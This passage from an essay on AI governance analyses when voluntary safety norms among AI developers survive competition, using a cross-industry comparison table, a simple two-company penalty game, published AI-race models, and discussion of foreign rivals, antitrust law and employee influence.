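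Amodei's position had moved further by 30 November, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He now wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he also proposed letting the government block the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, even if no disaster was imminent. The essay is still an outline, and much will depend on who sets the limits and who decides that a company has passed them.

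### Is a careful company easier to move?

Anthropic responded quickly to critics on the bill. The critics may also have had some effect on METR's right to publish, although METR was negotiating too and had just published its own list of conditions. OpenAI's critics had a stronger case because they could compare its programme with an explicit promise, but OpenAI defended the programme.

Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He says those companies then become much more interested in it. If he is right, Anthropic depends on its reputation to hire, and criticism from people who care about safety is a greater threat to Anthropic than to Meta. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest the same thing, since the share of Anthropic's staff who signed was about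 three times OpenAI's. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want to fit in, which would exaggerate the effect on rivals, though even these candidates are responding to what the company says it values.

Anthropic may have changed its position in response to Congress as much as to its critics. On 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's essay, Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, proposed that stronger state laws should stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Her party had just won the House, and by then a bill that overrode strong state laws had a poor chance of passing.

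The changes also required Anthropic to give up fairly little. Rewriting a draft bill is a much smaller concession than keeping the pause pledge would have been, and complaints in February did not bring that pledge back. Critics had the most success where Anthropic's conduct contradicted its stated aims, so they could ask it to be consistent without asking it to adopt a new aim. They also depended on a leak, because outsiders could not object to the bill while it was confidential.

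Critics have not persuaded Anthropic to stop developing AI. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's second essay by again calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose the ban. Amodei wrote in the essay that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would still oppose a pause if those states joined it.

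## When a norm among companies survives competition

Anthropic and OpenAI made the same promise about outside evaluators on the same day, and two months later Anthropic had come much closer to keeping it. Other norms that campaigners have pressed on companies have had equally uneven results. The table compares these norms. Its entries on cost and ease of checking are rough judgements that assume a company takes the norm seriously.

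| Norm | Cost of keeping it | Ease of checking | Who applies pressure | What happens to a company that drops it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory codes (Nike) | Moderate, mostly for suppliers | Hard; suppliers learn to prepare their records | Students, journalists, shoppers | Bad publicity, lost university contracts | Higher wages in Indonesia; inspections alone achieved little |
| Bangladesh Accord | High for suppliers, lower for brands | Easy; engineers inspect buildings | Unions, campaign groups | Arbitration that courts can enforce | Most hazards fixed; still in force |
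| Cage-free eggs | Modest; shoppers pay much of it | Fairly easy | Animal welfare groups | Renewed campaigns | 64% of due pledges kept by February 2026 |
| Responsible Care | Low, because the code set no targets | Hard; companies assessed themselves | The trade association | Nothing, in the 1990s | No faster cut in emissions |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | High if taken literally | Moderate | Environmental groups | Little; American politicians threatened those who stayed | Closed after four years |
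| White House AI pledge | Low to moderate | Uneven; many promises were vague | Government, academics | A low score | Average score of 53% |
| Safety reports and frameworks | Low | Easy, once "release" has a definition | Governments, PauseAI, journalists | Critical press | Ten of 16 Seoul signatories published a framework; some reports came late |
| Good grades on the AI Safety Index | Low for documents, very high for control of superhuman AI | Moderate; experts judge | Future of Life Institute | A lower grade | Leaders disclosed more; most low-rated companies slipped back |
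| Staff freedom to speak | Low | Easy for contracts, hard for retaliation | Staff, journalists | Scandal, harder recruitment | Companies softened several bans; disputes over dismissals continue |
| Limits on military use | High once the government objects | Hard; networks are secret | Staff, some customers | Resignations; the government punished the company that kept its limits | Google gave way; Anthropic held out |
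| Pause pledge | Very high | Hard | Safety researchers, staff | Criticism | Weakened, though companies made short pauses after incidents |
| Embedded evaluators | Low to moderate | Fairly easy; outsiders can compare terms | Researchers, former staff, journalists | Criticism | Close to the promise at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI |

Most of the norms that lasted were cheap, easy to check, or both. Responsible Care cost its members little but did not speed up their progress, since nobody outside could tell who was following it. The Bangladesh Accord was expensive, but engineers could inspect the buildings and unions could take a brand to arbitration. It also helped that suppliers paid for most of the repairs. Being easy to check therefore seems to matter more than being cheap, at least while the cost does not threaten a company's position in its market. None of these norms held across an industry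 once following it meant losing ground to rivals.

### A model with two companies

A simple model with illustrative numbers helps explain the pattern. Two rival companies that care only about profit each decide whether to keep or drop a norm.

- Keeping the norm costs c = 2.
- Keeping it while the rival drops it costs a further d = 6, perhaps in lost customers.
- Dropping it while the rival keeps it gains g = 4.
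- Dropping it also brings an expected penalty P from staff, customers or the law.

The table shows what a company ends up with.

| | Rival keeps the norm | Rival drops the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps it | −2 | −8 |
| Company drops it | 4 − P | −P |

If the rival keeps the norm, the company does at least as well by keeping it when −2 ≥ 4 − P, so P must be at least c + g = 6. If the rival drops the norm, the company does at least as well by keeping it when −8 ≥ −P, so P must be at least c + d = 8.

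Suppose P is 3. Each company then does better by dropping the norm, whatever its rival does. If the rival keeps the norm, a company that drops it gets 1 instead of −2. If the rival drops the norm, a company that also drops it gets −3 instead of −8. Both companies therefore drop it and get −3 each, though they would have had −2 each if both had kept it. This is the prisoner's dilemma that people usually have in mind when they talk about an AI race.

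With P = 9, each company does better by keeping the norm, whatever the other does (−2 against −5, and −8 against −9). Both therefore keep it, and neither needs to trust the other.

With P = 7, it depends on the rival. Keeping the norm is better against a company that keeps it (−2 against −3) and worse against one that drops it (−8 against −7). The two companies can settle into either pattern, and neither gains by changing alone. Write p for the probability that the rival keeps the norm. Keeping it is then worth 6p − 8 on average and dropping it 4p − 7, so a company keeps it if

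6p − 8 ≥ 4p − 7, or p ≥ 1/2.

A slightly larger penalty reduces the trust required. At P = 7.5, a one-in-four chance that the rival will keep the norm is enough.

If P is below 2, both companies drop the norm and neither regrets it, because each would lose more by keeping it than it loses from the penalty. If Holden Karnofsky is right that many developers do not want to slow down, they are in this position, and a promise from their rivals to keep the norm would not change their minds.

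Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, analysed AI safety with the same kind of game in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They list five things that make cooperation more likely, shown here with the rough equivalents in the game: trust that the rival will cooperate (higher p), larger gains when both cooperate (lower c), smaller losses for a company that cooperates alone (lower d), smaller gains for one that takes advantage (lower g), and larger losses when nobody cooperates (higher P). They stress that companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on research. They also point out that arriving first isn't always an advantage, since a follower can build on the leader's research. Where that is true, d and g are small and the norm is much easier to keep.

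### What each campaign tool changes

The penalty P is an average, so it depends on both how likely outsiders are to notice a broken promise and how much harm they then do. Suppose a company loses 12 when it is exposed. If outsiders notice one broken promise in four, P is 3 and both companies drop the norm. If they notice three in four, P is 9 and both keep it, even though exposure does no more harm than before. Scorecards, published reports and staff who are free to speak all work largely by raising the chance of exposure. This is a good reason for campaigners to seek disclosure early, before they need to rely on outrage.

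Embedded evaluators also raise trust, because they can tell one company what another is doing. That helps when P is 7 but not when P is 3, where a company certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by dropping its own. Dario Amodei put evaluators ahead of any agreement to slow down. In the model, this order is right only if a company would also lose something substantial by breaking the promise.

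Campaigners can also make the norm cheaper to keep. Karnofsky used to run Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded the cage-free egg campaigns, and he told 80,000 Hours that they were probably its most successful programme. He thinks they worked because the change was cheap for companies and still helped the hens. Advocates had first worked out a standard that companies could adopt, and he wants people to do the same for AI by looking for measures that reduce risk without making a company lose the race. If c falls from 2 to 0.5, the two thresholds fall to 4.5 and 6.5, and a penalty of 7 is enough without any trust. Karnofsky accepts that this approach makes the situation better without making it good. He also works for a developer, which has an interest in campaigners asking for measures that cost it little.

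Recruitment can lower d. If good researchers prefer a careful employer, a company that keeps a norm alone loses less, because it gains some of its rival's staff. If d falls from 6 to 4, both thresholds become 6, and a penalty of 7 again makes both companies keep the norm. Anthropic's hope for a race to the top relies on this mechanism, which requires enough researchers to choose employers this way.

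A law raises P for every company at once. Governments can also penalize companies for keeping a norm, as the Pentagon did. Suppose P is 9 and the government takes 4 from any company that keeps the norm. If its rival keeps the norm, a company now gets −6 for keeping it too and −5 for dropping it. Both companies therefore drop a norm that pressure from staff and customers had been enough to protect.

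### Cheap norms and costly ones

The difference between safety reports and pause pledges fits the model well. A report takes a few people some weeks, while a developer that pauses can lose its best customers and much of its staff. If c, d and g are all ten times larger, the thresholds are 60 and 80, and a penalty of 9 makes no difference.

A demanding norm can seem secure for years if no company has yet had to give anything up to follow it. Anthropic's pledge to pause barely constrained the company in 2023, when its models were far from the thresholds, and it withdrew the pledge when the required safeguards became impractical. Google's promise not to build weapons lasted more than six years, which was good evidence that the company meant it, but weaker evidence of what it would do once its competitors were taking military contracts.

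A norm doesn't survive just because it is easy to follow. Most signatories of the White House pledge scored zero for protecting their model weights, although publishing a short account of their security would have been easy. No campaign had pressed them on it, so P was close to zero.

Survival is also an imperfect measure of success, because the easiest norm to keep is one that companies would have followed anyway. This was probably true of parts of the White House pledge. Such a norm looks like a success in the table, though it may have changed nothing. Campaigners therefore have most to gain from demands that cost companies a little more than what they would choose for themselves, where the penalty can still change what they do.

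Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 fits the model badly. It was expensive, no pledge required it, and no rival had promised to match it. Either Anthropic expected a larger benefit from Congress and the public than outsiders can see, or its managers were considering more than profit.

### Companies with little reputation to lose

In the model, both companies face the same penalty, which is unrealistic. A company that has built its reputation on safety loses much more staff and credibility when it breaks a promise than one that never claimed to be careful. The second company can benefit from a norm without following it.

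Suppose the careful company faces a penalty of 7 for dropping the norm and its rival a penalty of 3. The rival drops the norm whatever the careful company does. The careful company then needs a penalty of 8 to keep the norm, so it drops it too, and the least sensitive company has decided the outcome for both. Anthropic follows the same logic in its revised policy, where it promises to match its rivals' precautions only if every one of them near the frontier is careful.

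Campaigners can respond by pressing the careful company harder. Raising its penalty from 7 to 9 makes it keep the norm even when its rival doesn't, so it loses 8 while the free rider gains 1. Raising the free rider's penalty from 3 to 7 as well makes both companies keep the norm. The second step achieves more but is harder, because protesters have little influence over a company whose customers and staff don't expect it to be careful. Supporters of PauseAI's letter gave a similar reason for pressing Google rather than xAI.

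The evidence mostly supports this. xAI stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey, and Mistral and Z.ai missed the Seoul deadline by more than a year. Meta did improve, but legal deadlines were approaching, so the penalty it faced had probably risen for reasons mostly unrelated to reputation.

### More than two companies

Trust becomes much harder to maintain as more companies join the race. If P is again 7, and a single company dropping the norm does as much damage as several, a company needs at least an even chance that all of its rivals will keep the norm. With five rivals who act independently, each has to be about 87% likely to do so. If each is 80% likely, the chance that all five keep the norm is only 33%.

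Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found a similar effect in an early model of AI races that economists still cite. Each of n teams has some level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and the AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing. The enmity e is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster is

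1 − μ/(e × n),

or zero if μ is larger than e × n. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams run a 50% risk and five teams an 80% risk. With two teams and half the enmity, the risk is zero. The exact figures mean little, but they show that the risk depends on how much companies fear one another's victory as well as on how many there are.

The most detailed recent model, in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), gives a less hopeful picture of what one company can do. Each developer in the model chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Getting ahead improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them. Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that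 surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

If all three obeyed the rule that maximised their joint profits, the same progress would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. If only one of them followed it, the others would slow down somewhat, from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. That reduction of 18 percentage points is about 27% of what the common rule achieves, but it would still be a very large effect for one company's decision. In Gan's model, however, a small departure makes rivals slow down when the prize is large relative to the rest of their business and speed up when it is small.

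In Gan's model, a voluntary promise by all three companies to follow the slow rule would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much danger as the companies would require if they decided together. The risk also rises with the number of racing companies, from 53% with two to 81% with four or five.

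Gan also tests what audits could achieve, with the White House accord in mind. If every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, and it would fall further if the companies didn't respond by racing faster. Adding a common speed rule would bring the risk down to 4%. Norms about safety effort are therefore worth having, but some of the gain is lost if nothing limits speed.

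These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Gan set the strength of competition so that companies would race at the assumed speed, and the 75% is a judgement by forecasters whom many researchers would consider very pessimistic. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 4%, a much smaller reduction. The comparison between one company's restraint and everyone's is more useful than either number alone.

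### What rivals should know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams' knowledge of each other's skill can increase the risk. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk is 50% when nobody knows anyone's skill and 67% when everybody does. A leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front, and only a leader with a comfortable margin can be careful without endangering the lead. Taken at face value, this is an argument against the transparency that most campaigns demand.

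Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model two companies choose their speed continuously, and safety research advances at its own steady pace. Once the leading company's models get ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. Write α for how fast a company's profits grow as its own models improve, β for how fast they shrink as its rival's improve, and s for the speed of safety research as a fraction of full development speed. Moving together at the pace of safety research pays both companies at least as well as racing when the effective risk of disaster λ satisfies

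λ ≥ (1 − s)(α − β).

If racing would make both companies' profits grow by 20% a year, and safety research moves at 40% of full speed, pacing is better when racing carries a disaster risk of at least 12% a year (0.6 × 20%).

Fudenberg and Koh's results resemble the three cases of the two-company model, with the danger acting as the penalty. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is intermediate, the companies may settle into racing or pacing, and when it is high, racing is no longer stable. Faster safety research and more patient companies favour pacing. Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

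The two papers disagree because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and cannot react to one another, while in Fudenberg and Koh's newer model a company can respond when a rival speeds up, so seeing each other clearly deters companies from trying. The newer model is the better guide because AI development goes on for years and companies do react to one another. Armstrong and colleagues' work is still useful as a warning that a public ranking of whose AI is ahead may increase the pressure to race. Information about a rival's training plans and precautions gives a company reason to keep to an agreement, so campaigners should press harder for that than for rankings.

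Both models also assume that companies feel the penalty in time. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a repeated race game from two companies to several. In that game, unsafe development always has a higher payoff within a round, and the penalty comes later as private risk accumulates. A manager who expects to have left by then may ignore it.

### Foreign rivals

An American or British campaign has almost no effect on a company in China. DeepSeek has little reason to fear a protest in London, and staff in Hangzhou are unlikely to resign over an open letter to Washington. In the model, P is close to zero for such a company, while its gain from a rival's restraint may be large.

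*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines this problem for countries and finds that pacing rules in one country can raise the risk for the world. A leader that moves more slowly than its follower is overtaken unless it finishes first. Even a slowdown that preserves the lead shortens the time the follower would need to catch up later. An agreement between the two countries also weakens over time because computing power keeps growing while both sides pause. A country that cheats in the fourth year of a pause can reach the frontier faster than one that cheats in the first, so inspectors have less time to catch it.

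Competition limits what campaigns can ask of companies, but a company with a lead of several months over its foreign rivals can use some of that lead for safety without falling behind. Norms such as safety reports and staff freedom to speak burden companies so little that foreign competition hardly matters. A long halt, however, needs an agreement between governments. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that states could reach one out of self-interest if they came to see losing control of superintelligent AI as worse than losing the race. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a precedent for checking on a rival, the 1987 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors to their missile sites.

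In a September essay, Amodei proposed that democracies agree first and called for widening America's lead. The state-run *China Daily* then objected that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A Chinese developer has little reason to follow a norm that its rivals describe as a way to stay ahead of it.

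### Managers who care about safety

Askell and colleagues assume that companies want only profit, to see how bad things could get. They don't think this is true, and they warn that treating companies this way can help make it true, since a manager who expects every rival to cheat is more likely to cheat first.

Some managers act on their convictions. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and accepted a punishment that, by its own estimate, cost it billions. If a manager values keeping the norm for its own sake at 6, the two thresholds fall from 6 and 8 to 0 and 2, and the company keeps the norm even when P is 3.

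Concern about safety can also work against a norm. Managers who believe that their company is the most careful one will think it especially dangerous for a rival to win, so they will fear falling behind more than managers who care only about money. If that fear raises d from 6 to 12, the threshold against a rival that drops the norm rises from 2 back to 8, which cancels the effect of the manager's good intentions. Enmity has the same effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where it doesn't matter whether a team hates its rivals or sincerely believes that they will destroy the world.

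This makes it hard to predict how a safety-minded company will behave. It will probably keep norms that don't threaten its position and look for reasons to abandon those that might let a competitor take the lead. Campaigners who want more from it have to persuade its managers that being ahead matters less than they think, or that its rival is more careful than they think.

Managers also answer to investors. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments of that size needs its revenue to keep growing, so a long pause would put it in difficulty however sincere its managers were.

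### Antitrust limits on agreements

When P is 7, the obvious way for two companies to keep a norm is to promise each other that they will, but antitrust law makes such a promise risky. In September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies' leaders illegally agreed to slow down when they publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own.

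Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own statements. Amodei wrote that coordination on speed would need the government's help, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start giving the public more confidence in its safety. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint quotes both remarks. The Sherman Act is the main American law against agreements that restrain trade.

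Lawyers disagree about how strong such a case is. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the consumer group Public Knowledge says that the companies have made their position harder to defend by talking about speed, since economists first ask whether an agreement reduces output. He thinks they should have talked about developing safety protocols together, with later releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the long run and is lawful. The law firm Holland & Knight's guide for companies, *AI Pacing Agreements*, says that the statute on joint research gives only partial protection.

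The companies have asked Congress and regulators for an exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also call the request a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because the largest companies would benefit most from a rule that kept the market as it is. But an exemption could be narrow, for example by covering limits on training that a government agency had approved and excluding agreements about prices and customers. The question was still open in mid-November, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a safety slowdown among rivals needs special protection at all.

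A European case shows that the law can also protect safety norms. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the legal minimum. AI companies that write a joint safety standard could likewise agree not to exceed it. Campaigners should therefore watch for any agreement that discourages a company from going further than the rest.

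Unlike the companies, a campaign group can make the same demand of every developer separately, and each can accept it without talking to the others. This probably carries much less legal risk than a joint promise, but it leaves each company less certain about what its rivals will do.

### How AI differs from clothing

Engineers had agreed on the width of staircases and the strength of columns long before Rana Plaza collapsed, so the Accord could use their standards to inspect garment factories. Nobody has equivalent standards for AI models. Askell and colleagues note that even people who understand a system in detail may find its safety extremely difficult to measure, and that a company can be wrong about its own product. A developer may therefore break a norm without meaning to, and an outside evaluator may be unable to prove that it has. Evaluators have made progress on the terms of access,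 for which METR published a standard in October 2026, but they still lack an agreed test that a model has to pass.

Few consumers choose an AI model for its safety. Mark Zuckerberg argues that companies have a strong incentive to fix dangerous models because customers will never buy an unsafe product, according to Clubic. That may be true of a chatbot that insults its users or deletes their files, but it is much less convincing for a model that helps someone attack a hospital, because the people harmed never bought it. Askell and colleagues compare AI customers to airline passengers, who can't judge the software that flies the plane but are safe because regulators and liability law force airlines and manufacturers to be careful. Askell and colleagues give the same explanation for why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, although speed is valuable to them too.

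Nike's customers were not the people harmed either, but a photograph of a child with a football made them care. AI campaigners have had nothing as clear, though the break-in at Hugging Face came close. Businesses that build products on a model may be more demanding customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several such businesses that compete with one another and use the same supplier's model. In Tsoy's analysis, the businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, while the supplier may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of the improvement. The analysis covers everyday harms such as toxic language and misinformation, so it offers little evidence about catastrophes, but it suggests that corporate customers alone will not replace the missing pressure from consumers.

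The people who do have power over AI developers are their staff. AI researchers are scarce and well paid, they understand the systems, and they see internal test results that outsiders can't. Garment workers, by contrast, suffered the harm themselves, and employers could replace most of them within days. AI staff can make a broken promise more likely to become public and more damaging to the company when it does. No other industry in the table has employees with this much influence over its conduct.

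Employees have the most influence at the companies where campaigners need it least. Anthropic's staff were the most likely to sign *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, and no xAI staff signed it. Researchers who worry about safety choose careful employers, which raises the penalty for breaking a norm at companies where it was already high and leaves the free riders with staff who don't object. Many employees also own shares that gain value when their company moves quickly. Their bargaining power may not last either, because every leading developer is trying to build AI that can do much of their work.
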